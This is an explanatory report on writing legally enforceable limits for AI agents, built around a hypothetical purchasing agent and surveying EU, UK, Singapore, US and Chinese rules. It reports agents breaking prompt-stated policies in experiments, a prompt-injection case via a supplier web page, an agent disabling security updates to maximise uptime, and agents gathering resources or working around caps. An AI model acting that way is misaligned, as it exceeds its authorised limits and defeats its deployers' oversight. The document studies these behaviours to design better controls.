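# Writing legally enforceable standards for bounded AI agent deployment

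## What a bounded agent is and what makes a rule enforceable

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about the price of oak, while an agent built on the same model can look up the price, choose a supplier, place the order and pay for it. A bounded deployment sets limits on an agent's task, spending, time, autonomy and effects, and stops the agent when it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

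Engineers already use limits of this sort. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight major toolkits for building agents and found that all of them offered a cap on steps and a timeout. A software setting becomes a legal duty only if a regulator or court can establish who had to keep the limit, whether they kept it, and what follows if they did not.

An agent's ambition, meaning how far, how long and how hard it pursues its goal, cannot be measured directly. Rules therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities, such as dollars or days, that stand in for what the rule is meant to limit. An agent can stay under a spending cap and still try to buy everything the cap allows. This is called maximising, whereas a satisficing agent would stop once it had enough. Drafters therefore have to ask whether each clause limits the agent's ambition or only the proxy.

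### The agent and the companies behind it

A drafter cannot take a legal definition of an agent from the EU's 2024 AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act regulates "AI systems" and has no separate category for agents, although an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system. The paper instead describes an agent by function, as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. For a rule about purchasing, the ability to change things outside itself matters most, because software that only recommends an order leaves a person to place it.

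One agent may involve several companies. The model provider makes the AI model available. The agent platform is the service on which someone builds the agent, gives it tools and runs it. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its task. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The Act's term "provider" is broader than "model provider" because it covers anyone who develops a model or a system. As Nannini and colleagues note, an agent built on another company's model therefore gives the law two things to regulate, the model and the agent, and a different company may be answerable for each. One company can also hold several roles, for instance by building an agent and then using it.

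The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to act. Both affect what an agent can do, and drafters can easily confuse them. An agent with access to every supplier and the company bank account has a large action-space, even if a manager approves each payment. Another agent might decide everything itself but have permission only to read stock levels. A clause that requires human approval doesn't change which tools an agent has, and removing some of its tools doesn't change how it uses the rest.

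### A furniture maker's purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to buy materials. The agent places about 40 orders a week averaging $2,500 each, or about $100,000 in total. The company's first draft of the agent's limits has one entry for each kind of bound.

| Kind of bound | What it limits | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the agent may work on | Timber and fittings, from approved suppliers only |
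| Spending | What it may commit | $120,000 in any seven days |
| Time | How long it may run | 30 days |
| Autonomy | What it may do without a person | Orders up to $5,000; anything larger needs approval |
| Effects | What it may change or build up | Stock worth no more than $600,000 |

The weekly cap is 20% above ordinary weekly purchases, and the approval threshold is twice the average order. Choosing good limits is a separate problem from making them enforceable.

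The draft also needs stopping conditions, the events that must end or suspend the agent's operation. Ye and Tan include them in a formal "agent contract", which specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, budgets, duration, success criteria and grounds for termination. An agent under such a contract stops when it meets its success criteria, uses up any of its budgets, exceeds its duration, receives a cancellation signal or hits an error it cannot recover from. Their paper opens with a story from another source about a system with no stopping conditions, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Restocking the furniture maker's workshop is never finished, so the draft has no natural completion criterion (a test for when the task is done) and must rely on the 30-day term to stop the agent.

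### Hard limits and instructions

The furniture maker could write the $5,000 threshold into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, or set up the ordering system to refuse any larger order that arrives without an approval. Only the second is a hard limit, meaning that a system outside the model enforces it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompt rules "Pretty Please" enforcement. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a prompt changes how likely the agent is to take an action, but it doesn't stop a forbidden action once the agent proposes it.

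In two experiments, putting the policy in the agent's prompt reduced violations but did not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of threat episodes when it had not seen the policy. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a weaker effect, with the policy cutting violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, and the rate ranging from 25% to 85% depending on the model. The effect was probably weaker partly because that study tested policies that depend on facts the model cannot see, such as whether an innocently named file is sensitive. A purchasing agent would have the same problem if a supplier's approval had lapsed in a database it could not read.

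These rates are for threat episodes and risky cases, so the furniture maker should not expect six bad orders in every 40. But a limit that holds 85% of the time under pressure is a poor basis for a legal duty. Having a second AI model do the check does not solve this by itself. In *AgentPolicyForge*, three off-the-shelf models acting as guards still let through 10% to 17% of violations, and a specially trained guard let through about 8%.

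A hard limit in the full sense uses fixed logic. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a system outside the agent either carries out an action or withholds it, whatever the model does. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a supplier's web page and the agent obeys them, an attack called prompt injection. When the agent attempts the forbidden order, the system refuses it. The paper compares this to access control in an operating system, which cannot stop someone being tricked into running a malicious program but does restrict what the program can do. Refusing an order does not change the agent's goal, however, so the agent may try again with a smaller order or another seller.

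Some of the furniture maker's bounds are easier to enforce than others. Restricting the agent to approved suppliers takes little more than a list. The seven-day cap needs a running total, because whether the next order breaks it depends on earlier ones, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* shows that only a check during operation can enforce such a rule. Every order must also pass through the check, so a second payment card that bypasses the ordering system would defeat it. Ye and Tan note that the computing an agent consumes is observable only after the fact, so the agent can exceed a computing budget before any control stops it. The system can refuse an order in time because the price is known before the agent places it.

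### What enforcement requires

An enforceable rule needs a named duty-holder, a quantity someone can observe, a record that proves what happened, and a sanction. American air-pollution regulators worked through these requirements decades ago. Plants with the potential to emit large amounts of pollution faced a strict review before construction, but a plant could avoid it by accepting limits in its permit. *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (Hunt and Seitz, 1989) set out for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) which limits would count. A limit had to be "enforceable as a practical matter". EPA still lists the document among its guidance.

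The guidance drew on a case against the company Louisiana-Pacific, whose permit capped carbon monoxide at 78 tons a year and volatile organic compounds at 101.5 tons. Judge Alfred Arraj held that these caps did not count. Inspectors could check hours of operation or quantities of material against purchasing records, production records and the testimony of officers, but compliance with a blanket cap on emissions was "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". The guidance therefore told permit writers to limit hours, fuel or output, to require an operating log open to inspection, and to make each limit an independent condition, so that one could still be enforced if another proved hard to monitor. Limits should generally cover no more than a month, so that the agency would not have to wait long to establish a violation. Any longer limit had to roll forward month by month, and a calendar-year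 limit was never acceptable.

Hours and fuel are proxies for emissions, which the law was meant to control. Hunt and Seitz allowed emission limits in narrow cases, such as a plant that ran a continuous monitor and kept its data. That exception is encouraging for anyone regulating agents, since it suggests that better instruments can bring a rule closer to what it is meant to control.

The furniture maker's spending cap does well by these tests. Order records show every commitment, and "any seven days" is a rolling period. A cap for each calendar week would let the agent spend $120,000 on a Sunday and the same again on the Monday. The stock limit is shakier, because the value of a pile of oak depends on who counts it, when, and whether at cost or market price. As for the duty-holder, "the agent shall not exceed" names nobody who can pay a fine. The federal rules on hazardous air pollutants,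 as published on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, apply to the "owner or operator" of a plant, and a rule for agents should name the deployer just as plainly. An enforceable version of the cap might read:

> The deployer shall ensure that the orders the agent places in any seven consecutive days do not exceed $120,000 in total; configure the ordering system to refuse any order that would take the total above that sum; and keep a log of the time, supplier and price of each order, open to inspection.

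A penalty clause would supply the sanction. An inspector could test the second duty by submitting an order that exceeds the cap and observing the result. An inspector can also confirm that a prompt contains the sentence, but has no comparable way to confirm that the agent will follow it.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A technical standard or a government framework such as IMDA's is not legally binding by itself. The most direct way to make one binding is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation requires compliance with a named outside document. The federal air-pollution rules do this with test methods from private standards bodies, and a company that ignores an incorporated method violates the regulation itself. American regulations usually incorporate one particular edition. This prevents a private committee from changing the law by revising its standard, but it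 also means that the legal text becomes outdated when the technology changes.

European product law uses a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show compliance some other way. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year.

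A standard can matter in a negligence case even if it has not been officially adopted. When an agent causes loss and the victim sues, the court asks whether the deployer took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what that requires, though not conclusive evidence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court faulted tugboats for lacking radio receivers that would have brought storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. A deployer that follows a weak industry standard could lose in the same way. The drawback for a drafter is that negligence law usually applies only after someone has suffered harm.

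Contracts can make a standard enforceable sooner. Shops that take card payments follow the card industry's data-security standard because their agreements with banks require it, and a furniture maker could likewise require its agent platform to enforce the spending cap and hand over the logs. But usually only the parties to a contract can sue, and a supplier that profits from over-ordering has little reason to complain. Governments also buy through contracts, and they are much larger customers, so a government that buys only agents with hard spending limits can set terms for a good part of the market. An American supplier that knowingly makes false claims of compliance to get paid risks liability under the False Claims Act.

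### Precise rules and open standards

The drafter has to decide how much to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. "Standard" here means an open legal test such as reasonable care, not a technical document. For example, "$120,000 in any seven days" is a rule, and "no more than the business reasonably needs" is a standard.

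Rules typically take more work to write, because someone must first work out the right number. Standards take more work to apply, because each deployer must predict how a court will rule and each court must decide afresh. A rule is written once but a standard must be interpreted repeatedly, so frequent and similar conduct favours a rule. An agent that places some 2,000 orders a year acts very frequently. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

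The case for defining rules in advance is stronger when software must apply them, because an ordering system can compare a price with $5,000 but cannot apply a test that a judge will define later. *From Alignment to Access Control* reaches the same conclusion on engineering grounds, recommending hard enforcement wherever the policy is defined concretely enough to support it.

Rules can fit individual cases poorly. A $5,000 threshold holds up a sensible order for $5,200 and allows a pointless one for $4,900. More detail can help, such as separate thresholds for hardwood and hinges. Kaplow treats detail as a separate question from timing, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. But no list of thresholds will cover every way of staying within the limits while buying far more than the workshop can use. The furniture maker's draft would probably work best with its five bounds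 written as rules, backed by one open standard that forbids the deployer to arrange purchases so as to defeat the limits. That standard would be expensive to apply, and the company could not know in advance exactly what it prohibits.

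## What current law and guidance require of deployers

The furniture maker's draft requires more of a deployer than the main laws now in force do. Several laws apply to companies that use agents, but they contain few numbers, and none of them caps what an agent may spend or how long it may run. Governments have discussed such limits in more detail in non-binding guidance.

### The EU's AI Act

Agents meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, but that brings few duties by itself. A deployer's duties depend mainly on the agent's purpose. The Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. A furniture maker's agent for buying oak falls outside the list, but an agent it used to screen carpenters' job applications would be covered, even if both ran on the same model. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose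 agent to a high-risk use may also take on the provider's duties.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that even proper use may present a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the maximum is the lower of the two.

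Article 26 has a named duty-holder, a record and a sanction, but no measurable limit on the agent. Its six-month minimum applies to the logs, and its 48-hour deadline applies to authorisation for certain uses of biometric identification. A deployer could assign one well-trained person to oversee an agent that takes ten thousand actions a day, and a regulator would have no ratio to apply. The regulator would have to argue that the oversight was inadequate, and adequacy is an open standard in Kaplow's sense.

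The duty to follow the provider's instructions can make a number binding. Suppose the instructions for a hiring agent tell users to review a sample whenever it rejects more than 200 applicants in a day. The deployer must then take measures to comply, and an inspector has a figure to check. But the provider chooses the figure, and a company that sells agents has little reason to choose a low one. The Act does require the provider to build in some controls, including a way for a person to stop the system (Article 14).

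None of the Article 26 duties applies yet. They were due to bind most deployers of high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The Act's outright bans, for example on manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, already bind deployers of any AI system, including agents.

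### Consumer and financial rules in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under this guidance, a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to impose fines without going to court.

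The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before using it, check its performance regularly and keep a human in the loop to confirm that its decisions are correct. In one of its examples, an agent that handles refunds sometimes overlooks the company's extended returns policy. Someone with appropriate experience should catch this in a regular review, and the company should then quickly refine the agent's prompts and workflows. The guidance sets no review frequency or tolerable error rate. Refining a prompt is also a weak remedy, given the experiments in which agents broke policies that their prompts contained.

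Consumer law also limits how an agent treats customers, rather than how much it attempts. An agent that promotes chairs around the clock complies if it does so accurately and fairly, however hard it pushes sales. These rules hardly apply to the furniture maker's purchasing agent, because it deals with trade suppliers.

Consumers are starting to use agents of their own. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint statement on 30 October through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), describes how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and what each regulator is doing about them. Like any joint statement, it cannot create legal duties. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter about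 what the regulators expect of firms that launch such agents. The forum has also graded agents on a five-level scale from "tool" to "autonomous actor", which the law firm Ashurst summarises.

When Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said in a statement that day that suppliers must ensure consumers can easily control what an agent accesses and how much autonomy it has. Meta had already changed its terms and conditions after talks with the CMA. The CMA and the data-protection regulator also advised consumers that they can start with the most limited mode and should check whether a permission covers a one-off task or continues.

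In that statement the CMA derives something close to an autonomy bound from a general duty to treat people fairly. But the supplier only has to offer the control, and the consumer can set it to allow the most autonomy available. The duty also falls on the supplier, a different party from the one in the AI Act. A consumer who gives Muse a task is its deployer in the ordinary sense, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

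The FCA has more direct power over deployers because it licenses the firms it supervises. It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) on 24 November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether the firm built the agent or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The FCA's binding Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

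Naming senior managers makes it easier to hold someone responsible in a large organisation, but their duties regarding an agent's autonomy are less definite. A firm can understand exactly how much autonomy its agent has and still give it a great deal. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported on 30 November that the FCA had called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers and had given firms examples of good and bad practice. The expectations Albu describes leave each firm to choose those limits.

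Licensing comes closest to a binding limit on an agent's task. A company may need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) also reports this warning. An unlicensed company's agent may therefore explain how loans work but may not arrange one. Licensing limits which tasks an agent may perform but not how often, so a licensed firm's agent could still arrange thousands of loans.

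The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and to weigh the liabilities. A bank that refuses such payments acts as a gatekeeper, a third party that an action must pass through and that can stop it. So far, the FCA has not told firms to refuse such payments above a given sum.

### Singapore's framework

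The framework from Singapore's regulator, IMDA, is not binding, but it resembles the furniture maker's draft more than any of these laws does. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and it presents its recommendations as emerging best practice.

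IMDA advises deployers to prefer deterministic limits, which correspond to hard limits. For example, if an agent has to follow a procedure, the deployer should build the steps into the workflow in order. One reason is consistency, because different users tend to write different prompts, while a system-level control can apply to all of them. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define by rule, such as harmful content, which a model may detect better. When a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

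IMDA recommends that an agent's authority be limited in scope, bound to a period or session, and non-transferable. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs, and a person should not be able to give it more authority than they hold themselves. At the furniture maker, a junior buyer who can sign for $2,000 could not authorise an agent to spend $5,000. This rule is useful to a drafter, who can take the agent's limits from those the company has already set for its staff.

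A time-bound authorisation can still leave the task itself without a time limit. The purchasing agent can no longer place orders once its authority lapses after 30 days, but a manager who renews that authority every month out of habit could keep the agent buying for years without anyone asking whether the workshop still needs it.

IMDA recommends other controls that could become clauses. Deployers should be able to take an agent offline when it malfunctions, and should run high-risk tasks in closed environments with limited access to networks and data. If the person who must approve an action is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. Otherwise, actions could go ahead without approval whenever the approver was away.

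The framework sets no spending cap, but one of its case studies shows how a deployer might set one. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employees' records it can use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it, and records the attempt in a log designed to resist tampering. This arrangement has nearly everything an enforceable rule needs, including a number that someone has to justify each month, and lacks only a sanction, because Terminal 3 set the limit for itself.

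Another case study concerns Dayos, an automation company that replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
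| 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

The percentages describe Dayos's mix of tickets and are not quotas. A company with more dangerous work would have a larger bottom tier, so a rule that let agents handle "60% of tasks" would make no sense. A drafter can copy the sorting method instead. The furniture maker now sorts orders only by price, but a $4,900 order for oak cut to special sizes may be impossible to return, while the company could cancel a $5,200 order of standard screws the next morning. A Dayos-style rule would send the oak order to a manager but might not require approval for the screws.

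The case study shows that a company can run such a system, but offers little evidence on how well the tiers work. It reports that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but gives no error rate for any tier. A drafter would want to know how many tickets the agent put in the wrong tier, since the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

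The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with two American cyber agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter about which tasks suit an agent. It advises government, critical infrastructure and industry to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive process needs to exist at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

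A purchasing agent that commits $100,000 a week might well fail the low-risk test. In the document's procurement scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the actions come from a trusted agent and the logs look legitimate. Relying on logs to prove compliance is therefore risky, because a record of the agent's actions doesn't show who was directing them.

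The agencies' main remedy is least privilege, which means giving the agent no more access than its job requires. They warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because the agent can then keep using a permission that should have ended. If the furniture maker drops a supplier on Tuesday, an agent that loaded its supplier list on Monday could still order from that supplier on Wednesday. They also warn against leaving the agent's secret keys unchanged for long periods, since a thief can use a stolen key until it stops working.

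The document also deals more directly with ambition than the laws above. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They add that "over-optimisation" can lead agents to extreme or unsafe actions when nobody clearly enforces boundaries. Stronger boundaries would stop this agent from turning off the updates, but the instruction to maximise uptime would still give it a reason to look for another shortcut.

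Public bodies do not agree on how far deployers should go. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, while the FCA offers services to help financial firms develop and test agents. IMDA presents the payroll agent as an example of good controls, although payroll is sensitive. These positions are partly compatible if tight controls make a task low-risk, but the agencies' wording refers to the task itself. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC urged organisations to isolate agents from other systems, oversee them and tightly control their access.

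None of this advice is binding, though a court could treat it as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a British government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026, that aims to help the government learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation would follow. As Telecompaper describes it, the amendment does not impose limits on agents, but better information about incidents would help a future drafter choose them.

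### The United States and China

Two US federal initiatives deal with AI agents directly, and neither binds deployers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, and to support research on agents' security and identity. NIST is not a regulator, so any standard from the initiative would be voluntary.

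Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is still a proposal, released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). The bill is largely about competition, according to a summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026). It would give agents a right of secure access to certain large online platforms, so that start-ups could compete with the biggest technology companies. In return, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, use their data only when strictly necessary, and make clear to other websites that they had valid authorisation. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents and could act quickly against those that violated consumers' trust. NIST would identify technical standards for matters such as authentication.

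Loyalty would address problems such as a shopping agent steering its user towards whichever shop pays it a commission, but it would not necessarily make an agent less ambitious. A loyal agent told to find the cheapest flight could query every airline thousands of times an hour in its user's interest. The summary mentions protecting online services from abuse by agents, which could restrain this, but proposes no spending cap or time limit.

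State laws apply to agents through more general rules. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A deployer can still dispute causation or fault on other grounds. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will also require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to give notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Neither law limits how much an agent may do for a company that buys timber.

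China's Interim Measures on generative AI, binding since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. They cover matters such as content, training data and users' personal information. They do not apply to an organisation that uses the technology without offering it to the public. If the furniture maker were in Guangdong and ran its agent only for its own purchasing, the measures would not limit the agent.

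### Industry standards

The best-known international standards that apply to agents do not regulate an agent's bounds. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and an independent auditor can certify a company against it. The company largely decides which risks matter and how to control them, so a certified furniture maker might have an excellent process for reviewing its purchasing agent but no cap on what the agent can spend.

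The engineering association IEEE's standard 7001 defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. It could help an inspector find out why an agent placed an order, but it does not restrict the order. TS 104 223, a 2025 specification from the European standards body ETSI, comes closer to restricting what an agent does. It sets baseline security requirements for AI, covers human oversight, and limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. A contract or regulation could adopt that wording unchanged, but someone would still have to determine which permissions the agent needs.

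### How the instruments compare

The table covers the instruments that bear on at least one of the five bounds. It leaves out the joint UK statement, which explains existing law, and NIST's initiative, which is a programme for developing standards. "Binding" includes duties that have a start date but do not yet apply. Spending has the weakest coverage. No instrument in the table places a binding duty on it, so the furniture maker will find no official figure to copy for its $120,000 cap.

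| Instrument | Task | Spending | Time | Autonomy | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (high-risk uses, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Binding: follow the provider's instructions | Absent | Binding only in part: suspend use if a serious risk appears | Binding: competent human oversight | Binding only in part: monitor and report risks |
| UK consumer law and the CMA's March guidance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Advisory: human in the loop | Binding: treat consumers fairly |
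| CMA's statement on personal agents, applying consumer law | Binding on suppliers: let users control access | Absent | Advisory: check whether a permission is ongoing | Binding on suppliers: let users control autonomy | Binding: treat consumers fairly |
| FCA rules and November expectations | Binding: authorisation for regulated activities | Advisory: consider whether to accept agents' payments | Absent | Advisory: understand autonomy and the controls it needs | Binding: avoid foreseeable harm to customers |
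| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | Advisory: only the tools the task needs | Advisory: approval for payments above a set amount | Advisory: authority bound to a period or session | Advisory: approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Advisory: contain the agent and be able to take it offline |
| Six cyber agencies' guidance | Advisory: low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Advisory: restrict access to financial systems | Advisory: no outdated permissions or unchanging keys | Advisory: keep visibility of what agents do | Advisory: least privilege |
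| Warner's AI AGENT Act (discussion draft) | Proposed: show valid authorisation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposed: restrict the use of users' data |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Advisory: only the permissions the system needs | Absent | Absent | Advisory: human oversight | Advisory: the same limit on permissions |

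## Deciding what the rule should measure

With no official figure to copy, the furniture maker's drafter has to choose what to measure and how much of it to allow. Ideally the rule would limit the agent's ambition, but ambition covers several things. One is the size of the goal, which could range from restocking a workshop to cornering the local oak market. Another is how far ahead the agent plans. It might buy only what the workshop needs this week, or buy more now to avoid a price rise next spring. Agents also differ in how hard they optimise, meaning how much extra effort they put into a slightly better result, and in what they gather along the way, such as stock, supplier accounts and price data.

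The amount of computing an agent uses, the scope of its task, how far ahead it plans and how often it acts can vary separately. An agent could use a huge amount of computing to work out the price of a single hinge, while an agent with a ten-year plan might act only once a month.

### Satisficing and maximising

How hard an agent optimises depends largely on when it stops. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, a threshold he called an aspiration level. In the simplest version of the model, an outcome scores 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if not, so once the seller has a satisfactory offer, further searching cannot improve the score. A maximiser values every extra dollar, so it might always have a reason to keep searching for a better offer.

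One objection to accepting a "good enough" offer is that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Stopping at "good enough" also saves a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking only for moves that led to a clearly winning position. Eight moves by each player could unfold in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways, but this method left fewer than 100 lines worth examining.

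An inspector who looks only at an agent's orders may not be able to tell whether it was seeking the best offer or one that was good enough. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) explains that the best strategy for a maximiser is often to stop at a threshold too, for instance when each further search costs money. The paper concludes that researchers have to study the search itself, including what someone looked at and why they stopped. In one experiment it describes, participants had to indicate their preferred option at every moment, and the record showed that they stopped once an option exceeded their aspiration level. A purchasing agent's log could record the best offer so far in the same way.

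### Why an agent might gather more than it needs

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, such as acquiring resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The furniture maker's agent only needs to find cheap timber, but a larger stock, more supplier accounts and more price data would all help it do so.

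Making the goal smaller does not necessarily remove this incentive. Bostrom imagines an agent told to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had no better option. Bostrom also notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent when it is expensive or when competitors already hold them. A purchasing agent has to pay for its oak, so it has less incentive to acquire extra oak than to acquire things it can get for free, such as data.

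Several philosophers dispute the thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent can decline to pursue a resource that would be useful for its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also requires that agents pursue enough power to disempower humanity, and an agent might pursue some power but less than that. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires, but does not count seeking power among the convergent goals.

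Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that they will. Tarsney argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this is often not enough to predict what an agent will do, because its options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its goals. The usefulness of power is a better predictor for agents that could gain near-absolute power.

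An agent that fills a warehouse with oak is a problem for the furniture maker even if it never seeks anything more, so the drafter doesn't need to settle whether AI might disempower humanity. Thorstad's first point still matters, because the usefulness of a large stock does not prove that this agent will build one. Tarsney's point affects the wording, since a rule against "acquiring power" would leave a court to decide whether $50,000 of oak gives an agent more power than an option on next year's harvest. The rule should instead name the resources it limits.

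### Two agents under the same caps

Suppose the furniture maker tests two versions of its agent. Each places 40 orders a week with an average list price of $2,500 and may spend up to $20 on computing per order to search for a better price. The first version accepts any offer at least 5% below list. It usually needs three quotes, which cost $1 in computing. The second looks for the lowest price and stops only when the $20 is gone, after about 60 quotes. It pays 7% below list.

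| In an ordinary week | Stops at 5% below list | Searches until the budget is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Value of orders | $95,000 | $93,000 |
| Computing | $40 | $800 |
| Quotes requested | 120 | 2,400 |

Both versions stay under the $120,000 weekly cap, buy the same timber from the same approved suppliers, and stop after 30 days. The agent that tries harder spends less on orders, so measuring spending would make it look like the more restrained of the two. It also saves the company $1,240 a week after computing costs, which gives the company a good reason to choose it. Much of the extra work falls on the suppliers, who have to answer 2,400 requests to win 40 orders.

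The number of quotes distinguishes the two agents much better than spending does, so the drafter could add a cap of, say, ten quotes per order. But the agent might then download a supplier's whole price list in one request, or the company might set up a second agent to collect prices for the first.

### Tests for a usable quantity

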